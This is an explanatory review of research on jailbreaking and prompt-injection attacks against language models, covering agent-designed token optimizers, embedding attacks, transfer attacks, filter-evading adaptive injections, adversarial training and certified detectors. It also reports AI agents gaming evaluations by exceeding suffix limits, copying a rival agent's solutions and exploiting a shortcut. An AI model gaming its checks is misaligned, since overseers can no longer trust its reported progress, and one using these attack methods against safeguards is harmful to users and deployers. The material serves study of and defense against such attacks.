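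The best optimizers from Opus and Kimi succeeded on all 50 test cases, the best from GPT-5.5 on 92% and the best tuned baseline on 82%. On the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's succeeded 92% of the time and Opus's 84%. (In a separate run, optimizers that Opus wrote also got past an open safety classifier up to 40% of the time, compared with at most 10% for existing methods.)

Only the algorithm transferred to the new model, and the optimizer still had to compute gradients from Meta-SecAlign's own weights for each suffix. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that this defense was weak against a determined attacker, with a 96% success rate. Existing optimizers could also break it most of the time, so the agents added the last nine cases out of 50. Making a model print one word is also easier than making an agent carry out a series of actions.

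Another limit is that an attacker who can only type would probably succeed less often than the researchers did. The optimizers worked on token numbers, and the researchers fed the winning numbers straight to the model without converting them to text. A suffix might contain "study" and "ing" as separate tokens, but if someone types "studying", the model may read it as one token. The researchers did not require the suffixes to survive conversion to text and back, and they warn that some may not. An optimizer can, however, reject such suffixes during the search.

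### How much the agents discovered

*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms. Opus mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings. Of the 124 versions it wrote in the random-target run, at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier one. Many of its structural changes failed badly. One gave each position its own rule for narrowing the mixture, which raised the loss to 12.1.

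The most original ideas were ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random. They weren't the most successful, though. The best version with this feature had a training loss of 0.37, while the simpler combination of known methods reached 0.12.

When the researchers gave Opus only GCG to start from, instead of the whole library, its best loss was 2.12 rather than 0.12. That is a large improvement on GCG, but worse than the 1.70 that Optuna reached by tuning a better published method. Most of the agent's advantage therefore came from combining methods that people had already invented. The researchers argue that their results are a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their setup treated each complete attack as a single experiment. People can test part of an idea before building the whole attack.

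Agents also gamed the evaluation. In the run against the safety classifier, Opus ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and began each attempt from the best suffix of the previous one. This cut the training loss from 1.19 to 0.03 but did not help on new cases. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was competing for the same GPUs, looked up the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Without the held-out tests and some human supervision, part of the reported progress would have been false.

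GPT-5.5 found a different kind of shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so the agent started the search with the target already in the suffix. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any other optimizer's. The researchers wanted better search methods, so they told the agent not to pursue the shortcut and left this version out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned baselines.

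The shortcut still shows that the optimizers kept missing good solutions that existed, as in the known-solution test from 2023. None of the 33 published methods found a suffix that repeats the target, and neither did the best optimizers from Opus and Kimi. GPT-5.5 found one by reasoning about the task instead of swapping tokens. So even a loss of 0.24 reflects the limits of the search rather than the lowest loss 15 tokens can reach.

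None of this was expensive. The agents ran on subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, and each run used five A100 GPUs, which date from 2020. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment on random targets, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments. However, the resulting optimizers require white-box access.

### The same loop against a new defense

*Claudini* compares losses at a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how much less effort a successful attack now takes. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper partly by the same researchers, measures this directly. It proposes a defense against prompt injection that changes the model's attention layers. Each part of a layer gets a few learned gates that control how much information it takes from trusted and untrusted text. The gates can then block a web page from a part that follows instructions while leaving it available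 to other parts.

To test the defense, they had GPT-5.6-Sol spend 50 rounds improving *Claudini*'s best attack to defeat it. The resulting optimizer searches through mixtures first and then refines the real tokens. They ran it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with suffixes of 120 tokens. The table shows how much computation the optimizer needed to succeed on half of the test cases in two benchmarks.

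| Model | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, or the SecAlign defense | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ |
| Attention gates | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The gates made the attack about three times as expensive, which is a real improvement but does not prevent it. If attack costs fell tenfold every year, that increase would be gone in about six months. All versions of the model read the same kind of tokens, so the extra cost comes from the gates rather than from discreteness. SecAlign, which relies on training, added almost no protection against this attack.

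The same study also tested attacker models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. Against the gates, the best of them succeeded on at most 10% of the InjecAgent cases, while the optimizer succeeded on more than 50% of the same cases. The comparison is uneven because the optimizer had access to the weights, and any successful suffix it found along the way counted. Still, it illustrates why a defense that withstands a prompt writer may fail against a token optimizer. The attacker models may also have had too little to learn from. The one trained directly against the gates did worse than one trained against SecAlign, probably because it so rarely succeeded.

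### Attacking other people's code

The agents in *Claudini* had working code for every method and a score that reflected small improvements. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents without such a convenient setup. They collected 75 defenses for image classifiers and asked agents to break each one by slightly changing 1,000 images. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

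Of the defenses, 51 came from researchers' own code or from other people's reimplementations. The other 24 were exercises from a self-study course, which had rewritten known defenses to be easy to analyze. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result on the 51 real defenses, breaking 21% of them, but it broke only 54% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most exercises, 75%, but only 13% of the real defenses.

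The agent worked in four stages, and the number of real defenses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through shows where it failed:

1. Run the defended classifier on an image: 31 of 51.
2. Make the calculation differentiable, so that it has a gradient: 22.
3. Attack with the one-step fast gradient sign method: 13.
4. Extend this to many small steps: 11.

On 29 defenses, the agent failed before it had a gradient to follow. Messy code protected many of these defenses from AI agents in 2025. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, largely because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, as thermometer encoding did, the agent never found a way around them. Images are continuous, so discreteness didn't cause these failures.

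The scores rose quickly. The conference version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke only 13% of the real defenses, so the exercises were a poor guide to progress on the real ones. All of these models are much older than the agents available at the end of 2026.

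### Research agents since *Claudini*

A more recent benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), covers AI research in general and does not measure attack ability. It tests how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. A separate coding agent runs all the experiments, so programming skill matters little. The benchmark compares each model with the best of at least two human experts per task. A model gets a multiplier of 2 if it needs 10 hours of GPU time to reach a score that takes the expert 20.

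Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in *Claudini*, had a multiplier of 0.84. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, though with only eight tasks the uncertainty runs from about 1.2 to 4.4. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so newer agents reach a given result much faster. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

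Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published components, much as Opus did with ADC. But 72% of the human experts' submissions were also combinations of published components, and none introduced a new component either. *Claudini*'s optimizers can fairly be described as recombination, but so can most of what skilled people produce under similar conditions.

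The tasks in *TasteVal* are easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. An agent improving a white-box attack does have a scoring function, because it can use the model's weights to compute the token-forcing loss exactly after every experiment.

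## Protection that comes from hidden weights, limited queries and system design

The optimizers in *Claudini* need the target model's weights, which the companies behind most leading chatbots keep secret. These companies can also limit how often someone queries a model, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict what an agent can do. An attack on such a system may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the discreteness of language.

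The developer of a chatbot that accepts only text and has secret weights could publish the weights and keep the text interface, or keep the weights secret and start accepting continuous inputs, such as raw embeddings or images. If discreteness were the main protection, accepting continuous inputs would help attackers more than publishing the weights would.

Publishing the weights gives attackers the exact loss, the gradient and as many private tests as their compute allows. GCG and its successors show how much attackers can do with these while still submitting whole tokens. Accepting continuous inputs but hiding the weights lets attackers make changes as small as they like, but they don't know which changes help. Measuring the gradient for 20 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, one number at a time, would take 81,920 queries per step. Other methods can estimate it with fewer queries, but a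 chatbot that returns only text will often give the same refusal before and after a small change. Attackers could also prepare the input on a different model and hope that it works on this one. Publishing the weights therefore seems to help attackers more than accepting continuous inputs does, and most of the evidence supports this.

### Attacks that never return to text

Anyone who downloads a model can bypass its text interface and feed in embeddings directly. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, and doesn't need to preserve its general abilities as long as it provides the harmful information.

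Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, attacked four small open models by slightly shifting the embeddings of a harmful request. Their method, PEO, works like this:

1. Convert the request to embeddings, $E_0$.
2. Adjust the embeddings $E$ by 100 steps of gradient descent to lower the token-forcing loss plus a small penalty, $\lambda \lVert E - E_0 \rVert^2$, for moving away from the original.
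3. Generate a reply. If it contains a refusal phrase, start again from $E_0$ with a target that leads further into the answer.
4. Stop after four rounds at most.

The table shows success rates on 520 harmful requests. A reply counted as a success only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both classified it as harmful. The middle column shows results for an older attack that leaves the request unchanged and adds freely chosen embeddings after it.

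| Model | PEO | Added embeddings | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7% | 46.2% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 71.7% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6% | 18.1% | 23.5% |

Qwen3-4B largely withstood GCG but was about as easy to break with PEO as the other models. Its resistance to token search is therefore weak evidence that it would resist someone who has the weights. On HarmBench, PEO succeeded 37.5% to 50% of the time and GCG 7% to 26%. PEO failed on all four models for 36% of the requests, so even attackers who aren't restricted to tokens don't always succeed.

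The gap between PEO and GCG probably overstates how much using tokens weakens an attack, because PEO's changing targets contributed a lot to its results. On Llama 2, 21.7% of replies contained no refusal phrase after PEO's first round and 59.6% after its fourth, compared with 55.4% for GCG. The added-embeddings attack is a closer comparison, and it did worse than GCG on Llama-3.2-3B.

Rounding PEO's embeddings to the nearest tokens returns the original request word for word. Li and colleagues present this as stealth because the visible prompt never changes, but someone running a model on their own computer has no one to hide the prompt from. Sending the rounded text to a chatbot would just submit the original request. A text interface therefore blocks this attack completely, but it doesn't protect a model that attackers can run themselves.

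When a company builds an assistant on an open model, an outsider attacking the assistant has the weights but must submit text, so the token barrier still applies. *Claudini* reports successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign under similar conditions.

### Practicing on a different model

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can optimize a suffix on an open model and try it on the closed one, which is called a transfer attack. In 2023, suffixes optimized with GCG on Vicuna and another family of open chatbots transferred well to most of the commercial models tested. With up to four suffixes tried per request, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM 2, 47.9% to Claude 1 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. Without a suffix, no model complied with more than 8% of the requests.

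These results may overstate how well the method works. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of one of the targets. The suffixes could also fit the open models too closely. When the search ran too long, the loss on the open models stayed low, but the suffixes worked less often on the commercial ones.

Newer models have been much harder to attack this way. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, injections optimized to work on many tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. These injections were meant to hijack an agent, while the 2023 attacks were meant to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests,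 so the lower success rates don't establish a trend.

### Attacks by people on thirteen models

Attacks written by people also transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold range among 13 models that all read tokens. Robustness seemed to depend more on the developer's training methods than on how capable the model was.

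The organizers then tested every model on 2,679 successful attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-trained model requires exploiting more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection alone would produce much the same pattern, in which attacks transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. Suppose attacks have strengths from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeds if its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Every attack that beats a resistance of 8 also beats a resistance of 3, but only two of the seven attacks that beat 3 also beat 8. Real models don't fit a single scale this neatly, since the attacks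 that beat Opus didn't work on every other model, though many attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the same model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for optimized suffixes, which transferred better from Llama 3.2 to a less aligned Qwen model than the other way around.

Practicing on an open model is therefore of little use if that model is much easier to break than the target. The attacker then has to experiment on the target itself, where the provider can count queries and close accounts. Even many attempts may not be enough. Nobody succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts in total. However, successes on every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

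The competition gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the whole conversation up to the injection. But it limited them to a single message, so an attacker who can adapt over several turns might do better.

### Images that break one model and no other

A real experiment comes fairly close to the second half of the thought experiment, in which inputs are continuous and weights are secret. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images on open models and tested them on others, using more than 40 models. As in the 2023 experiments with full access, every optimized image jailbroke the model it was made for, and it did so within 500 gradient steps. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same language model or vision component.

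Attacking several models at once didn't help either. An image optimized on eight models broke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to break one, but failed on the rest. Only near-copies of an attacked model were vulnerable. When two models started out identical and differed slightly in their training data, an image optimized on one raised the harmfulness score of the other's replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Optimizing on eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well as using the target's own weights.

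Schaeffer and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that an attacker has far more options with an image than with a suffix. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. With that many options, an attacker can find an image that exploits separate quirks of all eight models rather than a weakness that models in general share. There are far fewer possible suffixes, so one that works on several models is more likely to exploit something they have in common.

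If that is right, an attacker might do better by restricting the image search. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) restricts it to favor patterns that don't depend on one model, and scores the meaning of the reply instead of its exact words. Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't shown that transferable images are impossible.

### Whether tokens make attacks more portable

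*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different explanation. Two models can behave alike while storing information in different coordinates. An altered input can therefore affect both models, but an altered internal representation may affect only one.

Their proof uses a network that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes the output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. Suppose the list has two numbers and $w$ is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the list raises the output by 1. A second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and uses the weights (0, 1), so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally, but adding (1, 0) to the second network's list doesn't change its output. If the list instead has 4,096 numbers and the second network rotates them at random, the best attack on the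 first network has, on average, about 1.2% as large an effect on the second, and half the time it moves the output in the wrong direction.

Experiments on real models, which differ by more than a rotation, gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues optimized 80 free embeddings on one language model and inserted them into others with embeddings of the same length. The inserted embeddings mostly had no effect, except between versions of a single Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned in different ways. The attacks' results also varied a lot between runs on the original model, which weakens the comparison. The researchers then used GCG to optimize text suffixes on pairs of models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. These suffixes did transfer, though their success rates on the 14 other models ranged from 0% to 100%.

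Models share text more than they share tokens. Two models may split "studying" differently, but both have learned what it means, whereas the 17th number in an embedding has no meaning common to both. Pixels are also a shared input, though, and adversarial images do transfer between image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that vision-language models differ because each uses its own component to convert pictures into embeddings, so changing a pixel is like changing an internal representation. In support of this, their image attacks transferred when they skipped that component and optimized its output directly against the language model.

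There is decent evidence that text makes attacks more portable, at least compared with embeddings and with images for this type of model. It's less clear that discreteness is the reason, because a meaning shared across models might be enough to make attacks transfer.

In these studies, having the weights helped attackers a great deal even when they had to submit text, while continuous inputs helped attackers without the weights very little. The evidence is incomplete, because none of the experiments had an attacker estimate a closed model's gradient by submitting many slightly different images or embeddings. Still, being limited to text mainly handicaps attackers who have the weights, and it may even help those who have to develop their attacks on a different model.

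### Restricting what an agent can do

Companies can also protect an agent with software around the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such defenses against prompt injection with an attack that adapts to each one. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro sees earlier injections and their success rates, guesses what kind of defense is active and writes a new injection. It does this six times for each goal, without access to weights, gradients or the agent's replies.

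The table compares this attack with a fixed, handwritten injection for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Deletes sentences that look like injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Deletes sentences that look like injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model delete injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
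| DRIFT | Plans the agent's actions and checks departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

In one example of how the filters failed, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker partly controls. The fixed injection addresses the AI directly, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. The adaptive version looks like an ordinary bill with new payment details, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker.

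Defenses that restrict actions were harder to defeat. Progent derives rules for the agent's tool use from the user's request, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it only 7.7% of the time, no more often than the fixed attack. CaMeL, the most effective defense overall, has one model write a program based only on the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and a set of rules checks where each value in an action came from. Rewording the text doesn't change where an account number came from, and neither should an optimized suffix or image, so this protection doesn't depend on the input being discrete.

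However, this approach makes agents less useful. CaMeL reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks more than any other defense on four of the five models, and it needs separate rules for each set of tools. Progent lowered success on these tasks by at most 7 percentage points, but agents using it completed fewer than 7% of tasks on a second, more open-ended benchmark. ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive value comes from untrusted text, resisted attacks well on both benchmarks and lowered task success only modestly. Some researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

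Limiting queries did little to protect PIGuard. The adaptive attack succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds, compared with 30.8% after twelve. A query limit would seriously hinder the random search attack, which can take 100,000 queries, but not a language model that starts from published attacks and makes a few informed revisions. Keeping the defense's workings secret didn't help either. When Ma and colleagues told the attacker why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard had scored it, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. With this feedback, the attacker concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

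A defense can easily look effective because the model itself resists the attack. With no defense, the fixed injection worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defense tested on that model looked nearly perfect.

### Interpreting a failed attack on a closed model

An outsider often can't tell why an attack on a closed system failed. The model may have refused, or a filter may have caught the prompt before it reached the model. The suffix may have worked only on the model used to optimize it, or the search may have been too weak. Rando and colleagues add that companies update their systems without announcing it, so an attack that worked last month may fail today for reasons outsiders can't check, and other researchers can't repeat the test on the same version.

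Scoring can also make a defense look stronger than it is. If the company's output filter resembles the judge model that researchers use to score replies, the filter blocks the replies that the judge would have counted as harmful. The defense then scores almost perfectly, even if harmful replies that both miss still get through.

Rando and colleagues argue that worst-case security has barely improved, though they accept that newer models may be harder than older ones to break with typical attacks. They also discuss whether layers of filters and secrecy are good enough in practice. They agree that these layers have clearly protected users, but warn that the layers also prevent rigorous testing and may hide serious weaknesses.

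Only the company, or an evaluator with the same access, can turn off the filters and compare attacks through text with attacks through embeddings.

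## What discreteness gives and costs the defender

Developers have their own models' weights, so they can run stronger attacks than most outsiders. They need strong attacks to find out how a model behaves in the worst case and to train it to behave better. Discreteness makes both jobs harder because searching over tokens is slow and unreliable. But it also gives defenders some help, because many optimized text attacks look like gibberish, which software can detect.

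### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand attacks by training it on attacks against itself. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the standard version as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

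Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part is an attack that searches for the change δ that causes the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the model's weights θ to lower that loss. The attack then has to run again, because the old δ may not be the worst case for the new weights.

In adversarial training on images, an attack of a few gradient steps is enough to be useful. A GCG attack with the original settings takes 256,000 evaluations. R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, went through 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked prompts in each, or 64,000 attacks in total. Full GCG searches would have taken more than 16 billion evaluations. Running only five GCG steps per prompt cut the total to about 166 million.

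*MixAT* (2025), a paper on a cheaper training method, reports that even the shortened version took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $192. Running all 500 steps would have cost roughly 100 times as much, or about $19,000, for a model with 7 billion parameters. A large company could afford that, but the cost grows roughly in proportion to model size.

Preparing all the attacks before training starts would take less compute, but it protects the model less well. When *MixAT* tested this with its own method, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on one model and from 25% to 52.5% on another.

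### Training on embeddings instead of tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with an attack on embeddings. The attack can move each token's embedding only a small distance, typically 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Its ten gradient steps take 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's shortened GCG. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) likewise gives the computation needed to find strong jailbreak prompts as the reason for training on embeddings.

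During training, the attack alters the model's input while the model learns to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The model also trains on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The table shows how often three attacks that submit real text succeeded on 40 harmful requests before and after this training.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
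| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training on embeddings clearly protected these models against GCG, although nothing guaranteed that it would. In the earlier example, the training would move "dog" by at most about 0.09, while "cat" is 0.45 away. The region the training covers therefore contains no other real token and no suffix.

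A region large enough to include every possible text would give a guarantee, but the attack could then turn any request into any other, so the model would have to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues saw a milder form of this tradeoff on Gemma, where some settings made the model very robust but useless.

Training on small changes to embeddings should also help against token attacks if both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. For example, if a suffix and a slight shift in the embeddings both suppress the same internal refusal signal, a model that learns to preserve the signal despite the shift should also resist the suffix better. Two results give this some support. The same fine-tuning without attacks produced no real improvement against GCG. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under the embedding attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, though the reported p-value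 implies that the comparison included only four models.

An attack that works through meaning may not affect that signal. PAIR can present a harmful request as fiction or as safety research, so that the model never identifies it as something to refuse. The new wording's embeddings are also far from those of the original request. This would explain why the training did nothing against PAIR on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral.

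These models still depend on the text interface. An attacker who could change the embeddings without limit broke all of them.

### Combining paraphrases with embeddings

MixAT combines discrete and continuous changes to requests during training. A language model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the embedding attack then starts from the rewritten version. About half of the training batches use these paraphrases, and the rest use the original requests.

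The next table compares training methods on Zephyr-7B. In the "any attack" column, a request counts as broken if at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests the model answered.

| Training | Paraphrases | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 65% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
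| Embeddings only | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on embeddings alone stopped most GCG suffixes but let 40% of the paraphrases through, while training on paraphrases alone did the reverse. MixAT, which combines the two, closed most of both gaps for about $11. Adding GCG suffixes, each optimized for 100 steps, to just 10% of the training mix raised the cost to about $80.

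Much of the added safety comes with more refusals. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT cut the share of harmless requests answered from 98% to 40%. The attack success rates are also less certain than they look, because each comes from 40 requests. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time on Zephyr after embedding training, but in the *MixAT* tests it succeeded 42.5% of the time on what appears to be the same model. None of these tests used an attack designed around the defense. Nasr and colleagues did design such attacks, and they broke other trained models 96% to 100% of the time.

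### Filters that look for gibberish

A suffix of unrelated tokens is easy to recognize because a language model finds it extremely improbable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold. If each token in an ordinary sentence has a probability of about 1 in 16, the sentence has a perplexity of about 16, while a suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000. But averaging over the whole prompt can hide the suffix. With 20 gibberish tokens after 180 ordinary ones, the prompt's perplexity is only about 30, so a filter works better if it checks short stretches separately.

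*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* tested such a filter on three open chatbots. When the attacker optimized suffixes without knowing about the filter, it worked fairly well. Vicuna refused none of GCG's prompts without the filter and 72% with it. But when the attacker optimized against the model and filter together, all three chatbots refused 0% of the prompts. (The study counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, which may exaggerate the harm.)

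Small mistakes by the attacker can make this filter look much stronger than it is. On Llama 3 8B, a 100-step attack on the complete system succeeded 88% of the time. The success rate was only 8% when the attack left the filter out of the search, and 9% when the final text could split into different tokens from the ones optimized.

Attackers can also write fluent text from the start. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) includes an attack called BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time from candidates to which a language model assigns high probability. BEAST got past the paper's perplexity filter on a random sample of prompts. PAIR and TAP also write ordinary language. A perplexity filter therefore makes token search harder by ruling out most of the 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes, but it offers little protection against attacks that use fluent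 text.

### Guarantees for a few changed tokens

Because text consists of separate tokens, a defender can count how many an attacker has changed. For small numbers of changes, the defender can prove that no choice of replacement tokens will work. This proof is called a certificate. In a 20-token request with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 475 billion ways to replace two tokens, and a single certificate can cover all of them.

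The worst-case robustness study certifies a safety detector, a model that decides whether a request is harmful. One version hides each token at random with probability β and runs the detector on many such copies. Let $g(x)$ be the share of copies of a harmful request $x$ that the detector flags. If the attacker changes $d$ tokens to produce $x'$, then:

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

The reason is that all $d$ changed tokens are hidden in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, so those copies are the same as they would be without the attack. The bound is for the worst case, in which the detector flags none of the other copies. Suppose β is 0.1 and the detector flags 99.5% of copies of the original request. After two changes, it must still flag at least 0.5% of them. After three changes, the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

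A similar method, which replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, certified a detector based on GPT-4o for an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. When changes were confined to the text after the first ten tokens, a detector based on Llama 3 8B was certified for an average of 6.41 changes. Attackers commonly use 20-token suffixes, and rewording a request can change every token.

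Even these small guarantees depend on a very sensitive detector. It treats a request as harmful if it flags more than about one copy in 22,000, and computing the certificates took a million copies per request. In a smaller comparison, raising the threshold to 10% of copies reduced the average guarantee to zero tokens. The certificates also cover only the detector's decision, so they don't prove that the chatbot's reply is safe.

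Better mathematics could not extend the first guarantee much, because the researchers estimated that changing about three tokens was typically enough to make one of these requests harmless, and a good detector should then stop flagging it. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Discreteness isn't essential to this approach, since researchers can certify image classifiers in a similar way by adding random noise to the pixels.

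### GPT-Red: training an attacker alongside its targets

Like Nasr and colleagues, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, GPT-Red, but on a far larger scale (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models train against each other. Each round works roughly like this:

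1. Choose a task for a defender, a harmful goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may write, such as a web page, an email or a file.
2. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender. It sees what the defender does, often with token probabilities, and revises its attack.
3. Reject attacks that break the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. Run the defender with the attacker's final text in place.
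5. Reward the attacker if the attack succeeds, and reward the defender if it resists and completes its original task. Update both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. Training against many defenders instead of one kept the attacker's strategies varied, because the attacker learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses.

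The training concentrated on prompt injection in web browsing, email and calendar tools, other software tools and coding. It also included attacks hidden in images and some ordinary jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red was trained less on these and on attacks over several turns. The whole run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

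OpenAI has its models' weights, so it could have relied on token search. Wallace and colleagues consider token search methods complementary to their own, but note that these methods often need many queries and transfer poorly to new models. The token probabilities do give GPT-Red some of the feedback that a random token search uses.

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers recreated scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and had it attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack, and better when it could test drafts on the target first. Practicing on other OpenAI models may have helped GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people might still find kinds of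 attack that it would not try.

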